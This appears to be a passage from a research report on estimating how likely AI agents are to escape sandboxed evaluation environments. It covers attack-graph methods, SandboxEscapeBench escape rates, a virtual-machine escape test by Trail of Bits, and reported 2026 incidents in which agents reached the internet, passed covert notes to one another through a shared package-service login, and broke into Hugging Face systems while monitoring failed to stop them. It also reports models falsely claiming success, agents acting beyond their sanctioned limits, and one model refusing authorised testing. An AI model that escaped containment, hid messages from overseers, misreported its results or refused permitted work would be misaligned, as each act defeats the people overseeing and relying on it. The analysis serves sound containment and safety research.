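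Nexpose's failure was not unusual. *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011) tested seven popular scanners on a network of 28 machines. Sommestad and Sandström cite it for the estimate that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. Scans that could log in to the machines were good enough to use, but still needed manual checks. The scanners were less accurate on Linux than on Windows, which is a problem for containment because most containers run on Linux.

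Repeated scans of an unchanged system may give different results, which could change the attack graph built from them. *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, a student thesis, found that neither Nexpose nor the open-source scanner OpenVAS was both accurate and consistent.

Many flaws that a scanner does report are hard to exploit in practice. For *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe (2020) scanned 1,179 machines with OpenVAS and automatically tried the matching exploits from Metasploit, a public collection of attack programs. Only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The exploit for CVE-2008-4250 worked in 40 of 53 attempts, while EternalBlue, a famous exploit, worked in 33 of 236. Some attempts probably failed because the scanner had reported flaws that weren't there. Holm and Rodhe also left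 most of each exploit's settings unchanged, so a skilled attacker who adapted them would probably have succeeded more often.

They then trained a model to predict which exploits would work. It was right 98.2% of the time, but a model that always predicted failure would have been right at least 96% of the time. It identified about 68% of the successful cases, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. The two most useful inputs were the length of the exploit's code and the number of software versions the exploit supported. Neither would be available in advance for an AI agent that writes its own exploit.

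### Severity scores and the time an attack takes

In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (2012), Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson tested whether severity scores predict how long a break-in takes. They calculated 18 metrics from CVSS data and compared them with the time attackers needed for 34 successful attacks in an international exercise. None of the metrics correlated strongly with the time taken, according to Holm and Rodhe's later summary.

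Metrics that used more of the CVSS data did better than those based only on a machine's most severe flaw. This somewhat supports combining flaws, as attack graphs do, although the study did not test attack graphs. It also covered only successful attacks, so it cannot show whether the metrics would have identified the machines that attackers failed to compromise.

### Later validations

Two studies from 2026 tested parts of the method empirically. In one, *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) replaced probabilities based on CVSS with success rates from laboratory trials. They ran exploits repeatedly against four kinds of flaw at three levels of protection, restoring the virtual machine before each attempt. One exploit failed all 100 times against a well-protected program, although the CVSS conversion gave it a 0.85 chance of success. Exploits for another kind of flaw, which let an attacker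 pass commands to the system, worked every time at every level of protection.

Putting the measured rates into an attack graph of five machines raised the estimated chance of reaching the target from 0.40 to 0.89. The change shows how much the estimate depends on its inputs, but nobody attacked the five-machine network as a whole to test whether 0.89 is correct. The researchers warn that a measured rate reflects the particular exploit they used. A better exploit might succeed where theirs failed 100 times.

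*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) compared MulVAL's graphs with the known solutions to 54 web-hacking exercises. MulVAL found a path to the goal in every exercise, but in 24 of them no path contained any of the flaws needed for the intended solution. Checking only whether a path existed would not have revealed this mismatch. On average, 84% of the paths in a graph were irrelevant to the intended solution, though some may have been real alternatives.

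Other validations involve no attacks. In *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018), five experts judged whether six predictions of an attacker's next moves were reasonable. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) compares its estimates with earlier research results. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs drawn by language models with those drawn by human experts. Such comparisons can reveal mistakes, but a new model that agrees with mistaken experts or earlier models will be wrong too.

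### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

A set of probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. Of all the attack steps given a 0.3 chance of success, for example, about 30% should succeed. In symbols, for every stated probability *p*,

P(success | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

Calibration alone does not make a prediction useful. In the MulVAL test, 40 of the 199 machines were compromised. Giving every machine a 0.2 chance of compromise would therefore have been well calibrated, but it would not have distinguished weak machines from strong ones. MulVAL predicted only "possible" or "impossible" in that test, so there were no probabilities to check.

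The closest thing to a calibration test concerns experts' estimates for a single attack step. For *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012), 15 participants in a cyber defence exercise estimated how often attempts to run code on another machine would succeed under various conditions. A formula fitted to their answers gave a success rate of 80.5% for the conditions closest to those in the exercise, but attackers succeeded in only 56 of 169 attempts (33%).

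| System attacked | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| External firewall | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Customer portal | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Public website | 40 | 17 | 43% |
| Email | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| News | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| Historian (data records) | 42 | 9 | 21% |
| Domain names and time | 18 | 1 | 6% |

The formula gave all seven systems the same probability, so it could not have been right for each of them. The comparison also depends on what counts as an attack. Some experts may have imagined a series of attempts rather than a single one, and the attackers compromised every type of system at least once.

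No published study appears to have shown that the overall probability from an attack graph is calibrated. A direct test would need many networks, a predicted probability for each, and a record of determined attacks on all of them. Sommestad and Sandström's exercise, though large, had only eight networks.

Very small probabilities are even harder to check. When Sammartino and Pasquini's exploit failed all 100 times, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate was 3.7%. By the same formula, lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 38,000 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to that exploit on that machine.

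### Comparing designs and finding overlooked paths

An attack graph with inaccurate probabilities may still rank designs correctly or reveal a path that an administrator had overlooked. Some evidence supports this. In Ou and colleagues' 2005 study, MulVAL found a route to confidential data on a real network, and the administrators closed it. The university administrator who disagreed with Homer and colleagues' scores still accepted their ranking of two servers.

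But rankings can also be wrong. In the MulVAL test, machines rated impossible to compromise were compromised more often than the others. In Sammartino and Pasquini's five-machine network, two routes lead to the machine just before the target. Using CVSS, the first route had a 0.75 chance of success and the second had 0.54. With the measured rates, the chances were 0.01 and 0.95. An administrator who relied on the CVSS figures would have started by repairing the first route, which was almost certain to fail anyway. The researchers designed the network to show how such errors interact, so it doesn't indicate how common they are.

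An attack graph can help people find overlooked paths only if they can pick those paths out from the rest. In Sommestad and Sandström's test, MulVAL produced 495,360 paths for the eight networks, far too many to read. Sommestad and Sandström suggest ranking the paths, but also advise researchers to lower their expectations of attack graphs as practical tools. An evaluation environment with a few machines should produce far fewer paths, so using attack graphs to find overlooked ones is more promising there. Nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that use attack graphs suffer fewer intrusions than those that don't.

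### From office networks to agents in a sandbox

The error rates from these tests do not apply directly to containment. The attackers in the MulVAL tests started on the internet and could trick simulated employees, while an agent under test starts inside the system and may have no employees to trick. Testers also usually build the agent's environment themselves, so they can list the installed software exactly instead of inferring it from an external scan. This should reduce the kind of error that caused many of MulVAL's misses.

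Other differences could make predictions worse. The two teams had 48 hours and used only known exploits, whereas an agent may write new ones and run many attempts in parallel. People also give up on machines that look unpromising, but an agent might keep trying and take over some of the 74 machines that looked like false alarms in 2012.

The tests also provide little evidence about the steps that matter most for an escape. An agent usually needs a local flaw or a misconfiguration to escape a container, but only 6 of the 185 successful exploits in Holm and Rodhe's experiment were local. None of the tests against human attackers measured how often someone gets from a container to its host.

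## What direct escape tests measure

Figures for the step from a container to its host have to come from tests in which agents attempt it. Marchand and colleagues' SandboxEscapeBench tests this ability, and AISI describes it as the first systematic benchmark to do so. Two later tests, published in August and October 2026, tested agents against virtual machines and a company's own training systems.

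### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a weakness that the testers put into a container or the software around it. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs each container, and six concern the kernel. Ten of the weaknesses have CVE numbers, and the other eight are misconfigurations or excessive permissions.

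The file the agent has to read is in the hardened virtual machine around the container. Only the exact text of the file counts as success, which matters because some models wrongly claim to have succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 87% of a sample of its failed attempts.

The testers wrote a working solution for each task and had models run it to check that the task was solvable. One expert rated each task from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (an hour or two) by how long a security professional would need. Two other experts then rated the tasks independently. The three agreed well overall, with a score of 0.816 where 1 is perfect agreement, but any two gave the same rating on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

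Nine models each had five attempts per task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The instructions told the agent that it was helping an ethical security company and had to escape, but not which weakness to look for. The agent had a command line and a network connection but no search tool.

### The results

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped every time at difficulty 1 and 2 and in 40% of attempts at difficulty 3. The paper's text reports no escapes at difficulty 4 or 5, but its full table shows that Opus 4.5 escaped in two of five attempts on one difficulty 5 task. Opus 4.5's overall rate comes to 49% only if those two escapes are counted.

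Marchand and colleagues soon updated the paper with tests of newer models, using a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. The rates below come from the full table, which appears to leave out a few attempts that the text counts as failures, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All tasks |
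|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
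| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

To show how fast models improved, the update compares Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. It reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 56% of "samples", the paper's word for attempts, which contradicts the 0.49 given earlier. The 56% is probably the share of tasks solved at least once, since Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18. By that measure, Mythos Preview scored 100%. The success rate per attempt rose from about 0.5 to 0.84. Mythos Preview had 40 times the token budget, so some of the improvement on both measures may not have come from the model.

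If each attempt by Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.49 chance of success, five attempts would solve a task 97% of the time. The actual figure was 56%, because on 16 of the 18 tasks, all the model's recorded attempts had the same result. The 0.49 average therefore mixes weaknesses that the model could exploit almost every time with weaknesses that it could not exploit at all. Using 0.49 as the probability of a step in an attack graph would be wrong for nearly every task in the benchmark.

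The difficulty ratings are not a reliable substitute either. All four of the newer models did better at difficulty 5 than at difficulty 4, and three of them failed every attempt at difficulty 4. Difficulty 4 has only two tasks, so the reversal may be due to peculiarities of those tasks. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about basing step probabilities on how hard an attack is for people, as conversions from CVSS attack complexity do.

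### What changes a step's probability

SandboxEscapeBench measures something close to the individual score in Wang and colleagues' formulas, because the testers make sure a step's requirements are met. Its results show that no single number is right for a step, even when the weakness and the machine stay the same.

Token budget has a large effect on the success rate. Most successful attempts took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of the successes by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100. Averaged over many different weaknesses, success rose logarithmically with budget, but individual tasks behaved differently. On one task, the successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent needs a certain minimum and that shorter attempts would fail no matter how many were run. On another, the successful attempts varied widely in length, so several short attempts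 could work better than one long one.

Retries, which also raise the chance of escape, are cheap. Marchand and colleagues put the cost of many attempts at about a dollar each.

The researchers repeated the benchmark with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 after telling them the type of weakness or its CVE number. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models succeeded much more often with the hint, which suggests that finding the weakness is the main obstacle early in an attempt. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings while searching, and that the hint narrowed its search too soon. The probability of escape therefore depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that can read its environment's documentation, or notes from an earlier attempt, is closer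 to the hinted case.

The choice of model affects the success rate most, and newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, against 50% for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a change in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but their transcripts suggest that unwillingness also lowered its score. GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of the failures they examined, while Opus 4.5 never did. About 46% of GPT-5.2's attempts also contained some form of refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. A different prompt, or further training that removed the refusals, could therefore raise the score without making the model more skilled.

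### Crashes and unintended routes

Agents crashed their own environments only in the longer attempts. Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three new models. The median crash came 11% of the way through an attempt.

The benchmark counts crashes as failures. Marchand and colleagues argue that a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's access, which is reasonable if somebody responds. But if an evaluation environment restarts automatically and the agent continues, a crash only delays it, and the 0.84 for Mythos Preview understates the risk. Crashes also make it hard to tell what a larger budget would achieve. Success on the harder tasks levelled off as the budget grew, but the researchers can't say whether the models had reached their limit or had broken their environments too often.

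Eighteen of the crashes disabled the outer virtual machine as well as the container, so the agent affected something beyond its boundary without reading the file. An attack graph whose only goal is access to the host would omit this outcome, although a tester might well consider it a containment failure.

While developing the benchmark, the testers read transcripts of successful escapes and found that agents had reached the file by four unintended routes. Two used default login details left on the outer machine. The other two used a known flaw other than the one the testers had chosen for the task, because the old software they had installed contained both. In one of these cases, the agent had a prepared program for the intended attack but took another route. The testers then closed all four routes.

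The specialists who built the machine chose its weaknesses themselves, but their list of ways out was still incomplete. An attack graph drawn from that list would have missed routes too. A graph built from a scan of the installed software might have been more complete, since two of the four routes depended on published flaws.

Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their results as real-world escape rates because the test environments had planted weaknesses and no monitoring. Both make the rates higher than they would be in a well-run environment. The agents also did not have to be stealthy. But they had a simple design, with no web search or lasting memory, and the researchers expect that better tools could improve the agents' results. The rates also assume that the weakness exists, so they don't measure how often real environments have one.

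The benchmark leaves out zero-days because the researchers wanted a fixed set of tasks that would give comparable results over time. The set is already much less useful for testing the strongest models, since Mythos Preview has solved every task. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

### An escape from a virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test with no planted weaknesses. One tester asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to read a file on the host of an ordinary virtual machine. The host was the tester's own development computer, running an older, stable version of Linux. After each success, the tester made the virtual machine harder to escape.

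| Stage | State of the machine | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester's usual setup | A flaw published a few weeks earlier | The host froze before the attack finished |
| 2 | All of the Linux distribution's updates installed | Published flaws that the distribution had not repaired | Escape |
| 3 | Virtual machine software rebuilt from the newest source code | Zero-days, together with a flaw the distribution had not repaired | Escape |

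Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but only two meet SandboxEscapeBench's rule that the agent must read the file. The tester had no doubt that the first attack would have worked after some revision. The agent had written it within about an hour, although no attack program for that flaw was public.

In the second stage, one flaw had a patch but no CVE number, so an attack graph built from the CVE catalogue would have omitted it. In the third stage, the agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance, abandoned several approaches that failed, and found more zero-days than it needed. Its final attack used three. *k*-zero day safety counts how many distinct zero-days an attack requires, and the need for several contained this agent for less than a day.

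Two of the agent's failures support the standard advice to add different kinds of barrier and to remove whatever the agent does not need. The agent could not use one flaw it found because a separate access restriction on the host protected the file. Another flaw affected a feature that the tester had not switched on.

The test involved one model, one computer and one tester, who restarted the host by hand whenever it froze. The agent's own program ran outside the virtual machine because the tester expected crashes. This meant the agent could in principle have cheated, and the tester relied on being able to check the finished attack. The computer was also easier to attack than a careful laboratory's would be. These limits matter little for the main conclusion, because one genuine escape is enough to prove that a route exists. They are a serious problem for estimating a probability from the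 result, since nobody knows how many similar attempts would have failed.

The tester also tried the agent against a different type of virtual machine, designed for security and with very few features. The agent froze the host again but did not escape. Trail of Bits calls this virtual machine a substantially harder target and adds that the agent might have succeeded with more time.

Comparisons like this are rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't compare them either, because it varies the weakness and keeps the type of barrier the same. Anyone choosing between two designs for an evaluation environment therefore has little direct evidence about which one is harder for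 agents to escape.

### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

OpenAI ran a much larger test on the systems in which it trains and evaluates its strongest models. It published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on October 23, 2026, after several incidents in which models got around its restrictions. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), teams of agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to look for weaknesses. Even 100 billion tokens would be enough for 40,000 attempts at SandboxEscapeBench's original budget, or 1,000 at the larger one.

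The agents' goals were to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and pass information between environments that should have been isolated. They achieved all three in at least some experiments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped hardened virtual machines, and discovered weaknesses in almost every service that provided a limited connection to the internet. Most of the communication channels they found were slow and hard to exploit. OpenAI fixed the flaws it could, tightened its network rules, added monitoring, and worked with the developers of the open-source software involved.

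According to DIGIT, OpenAI stresses that it told the agents to find vulnerabilities and gave some of them source code and technical documents. An agent in an ordinary test run would usually have neither the instruction nor the materials, so the exercise is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. This makes it a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often escapes would occur, because it produces a list of escape routes, not the fraction of ordinary runs in which an agent would escape. Analysts could add the routes to an attack graph as new steps, but they would need another source for the probabilities.

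The range of goals is also wider than in the other tests. SandboxEscapeBench and Trail of Bits both defined success as reading one file on the host. Two agents that exchange information across a boundary have broken containment even if neither reaches the host, so an attack graph would need a separate goal for this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that the arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI. A safety case might include evidence from a long series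 of tests in which no agent escaped.

### What a run without escapes can prove

Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts and never escapes. If each attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A large *p* would make a long run of failures very unlikely. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* for which the chance of no escapes is exactly 5%, and to treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence:

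*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 attempts without an escape, the upper limit is about 3%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such attempts.

Marchand and colleagues use a slightly different formula, the Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions and gives a limit of about 3.8/*n* when *n* is large.

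| Attempts without an escape | 3/*n* | Exact limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 43% |
| 35 | 8.6% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.013% |

SandboxEscapeBench gives each model five attempts at each task, and a model that fails all five could still have a success rate above 40%. The single failed attempt against Trail of Bits' minimal virtual machine rules out almost nothing, since the exact upper limit on the success rate after one failure is 95%.

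Combining tasks understates how often an agent might succeed at any one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 35 of its attempts at the seven tasks of difficulty 3, which gives an upper limit of 10% on its average success rate across the seven weaknesses. The upper limit for any single weakness is still 43%, and a real environment might contain that weakness.

Short attempts are cheap enough that a developer can afford enough of them to establish a small upper limit on the probability of escape. At $1 each, 30,000 attempts would cost about $30,000, but if each attempt used 100 million tokens and the cost rose in proportion, they would cost over $1 million. The limit also applies only to a single attempt, so a developer that later ran 100,000 tests under a limit of one in 10,000 could not rule out ten escapes.

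The calculation is sound for one model with one budget in one unchanged environment, if every attempt starts from scratch. The result is unreliable when applied more widely.

Identical copies of a virtual machine share the same flaws, so any number of failed attempts on them count as a single case as evidence about virtual machines in general. Suppose 100 attempts, spread evenly over ten different environments, all fail, and each environment either always holds or never does. The number of independent trials is then ten, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 3%. Opus 4.5 nearly always had the same outcome on every attempt at a task, which suggests that this example is plausible. Any update to the environment's software can also add a flaw, so failed attempts from before the update are much weaker evidence.

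The assumption that *p* stays the same is wrong if the agent learns. The agent in the Trail of Bits test kept notes and returned to earlier findings over many hours, so a hundred short attempts, each started without notes or findings, would not have given an upper limit on what it could do. During reinforcement learning the model itself changes between attempts, so a limit based on the first thousand may be too low for the next thousand.

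A model can also fail because it doesn't try. At difficulty 3, GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 each had no successes in 35 attempts, so the formula gives both the same limit of 10%. Haiku 4.5 used its whole budget each time it failed, whereas GPT-5.2 usually gave up. GPT-5.2's limit therefore applies only to its behavior under that prompt, and its ability may be much greater.

The most serious problem is that developers release new models every few months. On one task of difficulty 3, GPT-5 failed all five attempts, which put the upper limit on its success rate at 43%. GPT-5.4 Pro, with the larger budget, succeeded in all five.

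## What the containment failures of 2026 show about the inputs

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported several cases in which agents reached the internet or other companies' computers from environments that should have been isolated. Nobody had planted the weaknesses in these environments, whereas testers plant the ones in SandboxEscapeBench, so these cases give some idea of which inputs to an escape estimate are wrong in practice.

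### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

Many of the agents that OpenAI trained and tested in the spring and summer of 2026 ran in containers without direct internet access. When a task required extra software, the containers could fetch it from an internal package service, which kept copies of public software and could download more from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, one purpose of the service was to reduce direct contact between the containers and the outside world. The service was therefore part of the containment boundary, and the agents escaped through it.

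| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first reach the internet through the package service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service, blocks the flaw it has found and resumes the evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
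| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The July 19 alert came 54 days after the first internet access and 11 days after the second. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered it, and OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face only the next day, although Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

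OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Nobody had told the agents to escape. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents that did most of the damage used an unusually large amount of reasoning, so an estimate of the likelihood of escape based on a typical token budget would have been too low.

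OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during these exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is encouraging for customers, but it is also a reason not to count on the agent's good behaviour in an escape estimate, since removing those instructions and software could raise the rate just as much.

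### A shared service and a shared login

Three safeguards in OpenAI's environment depended on the package service, although a plan of the environment would have listed them as separate. The agents had no direct internet access, most had no means of contacting each other, and they had only limited rights on the service. Many of the containers used the same login to the service.

The agents used that login to leave each other notes, which didn't require exploiting any flaw. In June they found a previously unknown flaw that let them turn the ordinary login into an administrator's. They reached the internet through the service's own connection. Multiplying separate failure probabilities for the three safeguards would have assumed that the failures were independent, which they were not.

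The notes also connected test runs that should have been separate. Agents passed on methods and passwords, so one could start where another had stopped. Rebuilding the service erased the notes, and OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs at the same time. Within about a day of the evaluations resuming, agents found a way to leave messages without the login. Their model had been in training while the first set of notes existed. On July 19, agents running on a different model found secrets that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used them to regain administrator access. A success rate measured on runs that each start without help from earlier ones would have understated what these agents could do together.

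Containers failed too. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers, the kind of step that SandboxEscapeBench measures. One of them then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service, which other agents had used to reach the internet the day before. An analyst with an accurate probability of escape from the container could still have missed this route to the internet.

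OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into paths "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Researchers have used the same argument to justify attack graphs since the 1990s.

### OpenAI, September 20

On August 18, OpenAI announced better security for its test environments. About a month later, an agent that should have been offline got limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was the first such case the company had disclosed since making those improvements.

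Containment failed because the network restrictions blocked ordinary web traffic but left a supporting network service open. The agent used that service to exchange messages with a public chatbot. Most of the replies were unhelpful, and the agent did not complete its task.

According to Zinner's *What Would It Take to Restart?* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but continued, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to stop. Someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

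OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true. Monitoring did produce the alert, but a later search of the logs found other successful connections that it had rated as less serious than they were, in some cases because the agent had received nothing useful in reply. OpenAI also had a separate detector for this type of traffic, but its settings excluded the environment where the run took place.

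Any estimate that gives credit for monitoring needs to distinguish detecting an agent from stopping it. Sheyner and colleagues' 2002 calculation included a probability that the intruder would be detected. In late May, on June 27 and on September 20, people or software at OpenAI noticed what agents were doing, but each time the agents carried on. The useful input would be the chance that someone stops the agent before it does harm, which also depends on who has the authority to stop a run and whether the mechanism for stopping it works.

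### Anthropic, disclosed July to September

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

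Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. But the models had no network barrier to defeat, so an estimate of how hard it would be for them to get past one would not have applied.

OpenAI reports that the agents in a test by the UK's AISI had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. AISI names the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause. Whether this counts as a containment failure depends on where the boundary was supposed to be. An attack graph with the internet as its goal would have given a probability of 1 before the test began, but that result would have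 provided no information about the agents' behaviour.

### Which inputs would have been wrong

The causes fall into four groups. Published attack-graph methods could have represented all of them, but only if someone had supplied the missing information.

| Wrong input | Example from 2026 | Could an analyst have put it in the graph? | Could the program have discovered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Anthropic's environments had a connection that the testers did not know about | Yes, as a fact about what can reach what | Only if the facts came from a check of the live network |
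| Omitted route | OpenAI's package service could carry notes between agents | Yes, with a rule for what the service allows | No, because the program uses only the rules it has |
| Unknown flaw | Agents found new flaws in the package service | Yes, as a hypothetical flaw | No, but it could have derived what a flaw there would lead to |
| Linked safeguards | Many runs shared one service and one login | Yes, as conditions that several routes share | Only where the link follows from the facts and rules |

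#### False facts

One wrong input can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates that an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a set of network rules, but there is a 2% chance that the rules are not in force. The chance of reaching the internet is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the input is wrong. Making the rules ten times harder to get past would barely change the result. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a figure for how often descriptions of evaluation environments are wrong. The Anthropic cases and the September 20 incident suggest that analysts shouldn't assume it is zero.

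A fairly simple remedy for this group is to take MulVAL's reachability facts from actual attempts to connect, rather than from firewall settings or a design document. An attempt from inside the container would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's environments. It might not have revealed the gap at OpenAI, where ordinary web connections failed as they should and only a less obvious service was open.

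The same applies to facts about safeguards. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the July evaluations. An analyst who knew about this monitoring and assumed it covered every run would have been wrong. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since an alert came quickly on September 20, but the company had improved its monitors with hindsight.

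#### Omitted routes

The package service was known to have an internet connection, because it needed one to do its job. The designers overlooked that agents could use the service for other purposes. To leave the earliest notes, agents needed only permission to write files, which the shared login gave them. MulVAL could represent this with a rule that anyone who can write to a service can pass information to anyone who can read from it. Its original rules covered gaining control of machines and access to data, so someone would have had to think of messages between agents as a risk before adding such a rule.

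An analyst who thought of it could have modeled all the agents in MulVAL as one attacker who starts in many places. That assumption would have been cautious, since some agents refused to take part after seeing the notes.

#### Unknown flaws

An ordinary attack graph of OpenAI's environment, built from known flaws, might well have shown no route to the internet through the package service. Counting the zero-days needed to reach the internet would have been more useful. Agents could contact the service and the service could contact the internet, so by Wang and colleagues' definition, one zero-day in the service was enough, however strong the containers were. The agents sometimes used several flaws, but the count is a minimum and would still have shown that the service was a weak point.

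The incident also casts doubt on fixed probabilities such as Zhang and colleagues' 0.08. Between June 26 and July 9, agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the same service. Blocking the first flaw kept the agents offline for only about a day of testing, which suggests that the service had many flaws these agents could find. However, an environment known to have failed is not a random sample, and one failure cannot refute a probability of 8%.

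#### Linked safeguards

Homer and colleagues' method handles this group well when the graph includes the shared element. If the package service and its login each appear once, every route that uses them depends on the same nodes, so the calculation does not count them as separate obstacles on each route. But people often describe safeguards by purpose, such as "no internet access" and "no contact between agents", which does not show that both rely on the same machine. An analyst has to describe the machines and accounts behind each safeguard, as MulVAL's input format requires.

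Links that pass through the model itself are harder to represent, because an attack graph describes the environment and has no natural place for what a model learned in an earlier, less secure environment.

#### A known flaw

One step in July belonged to none of these groups. On July 19, agents escaped a container and took over its host machine by finding and adapting a published attack on a Linux kernel flaw that already had a CVE. OpenAI states that this did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it gave the agents a way to move on to other internal systems. A scanner with up-to-date records could have reported the flaw, and an attack graph with a suitable rule would then have included the step. Existing methods are best at predicting this kind of escape, but it was a small part of what went wrong.

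### Why the incidents do not give an escape rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs and the number that failed, and neither is public. OpenAI has reported the number of exercises in the July evaluation but not the total number of runs in comparable environments.

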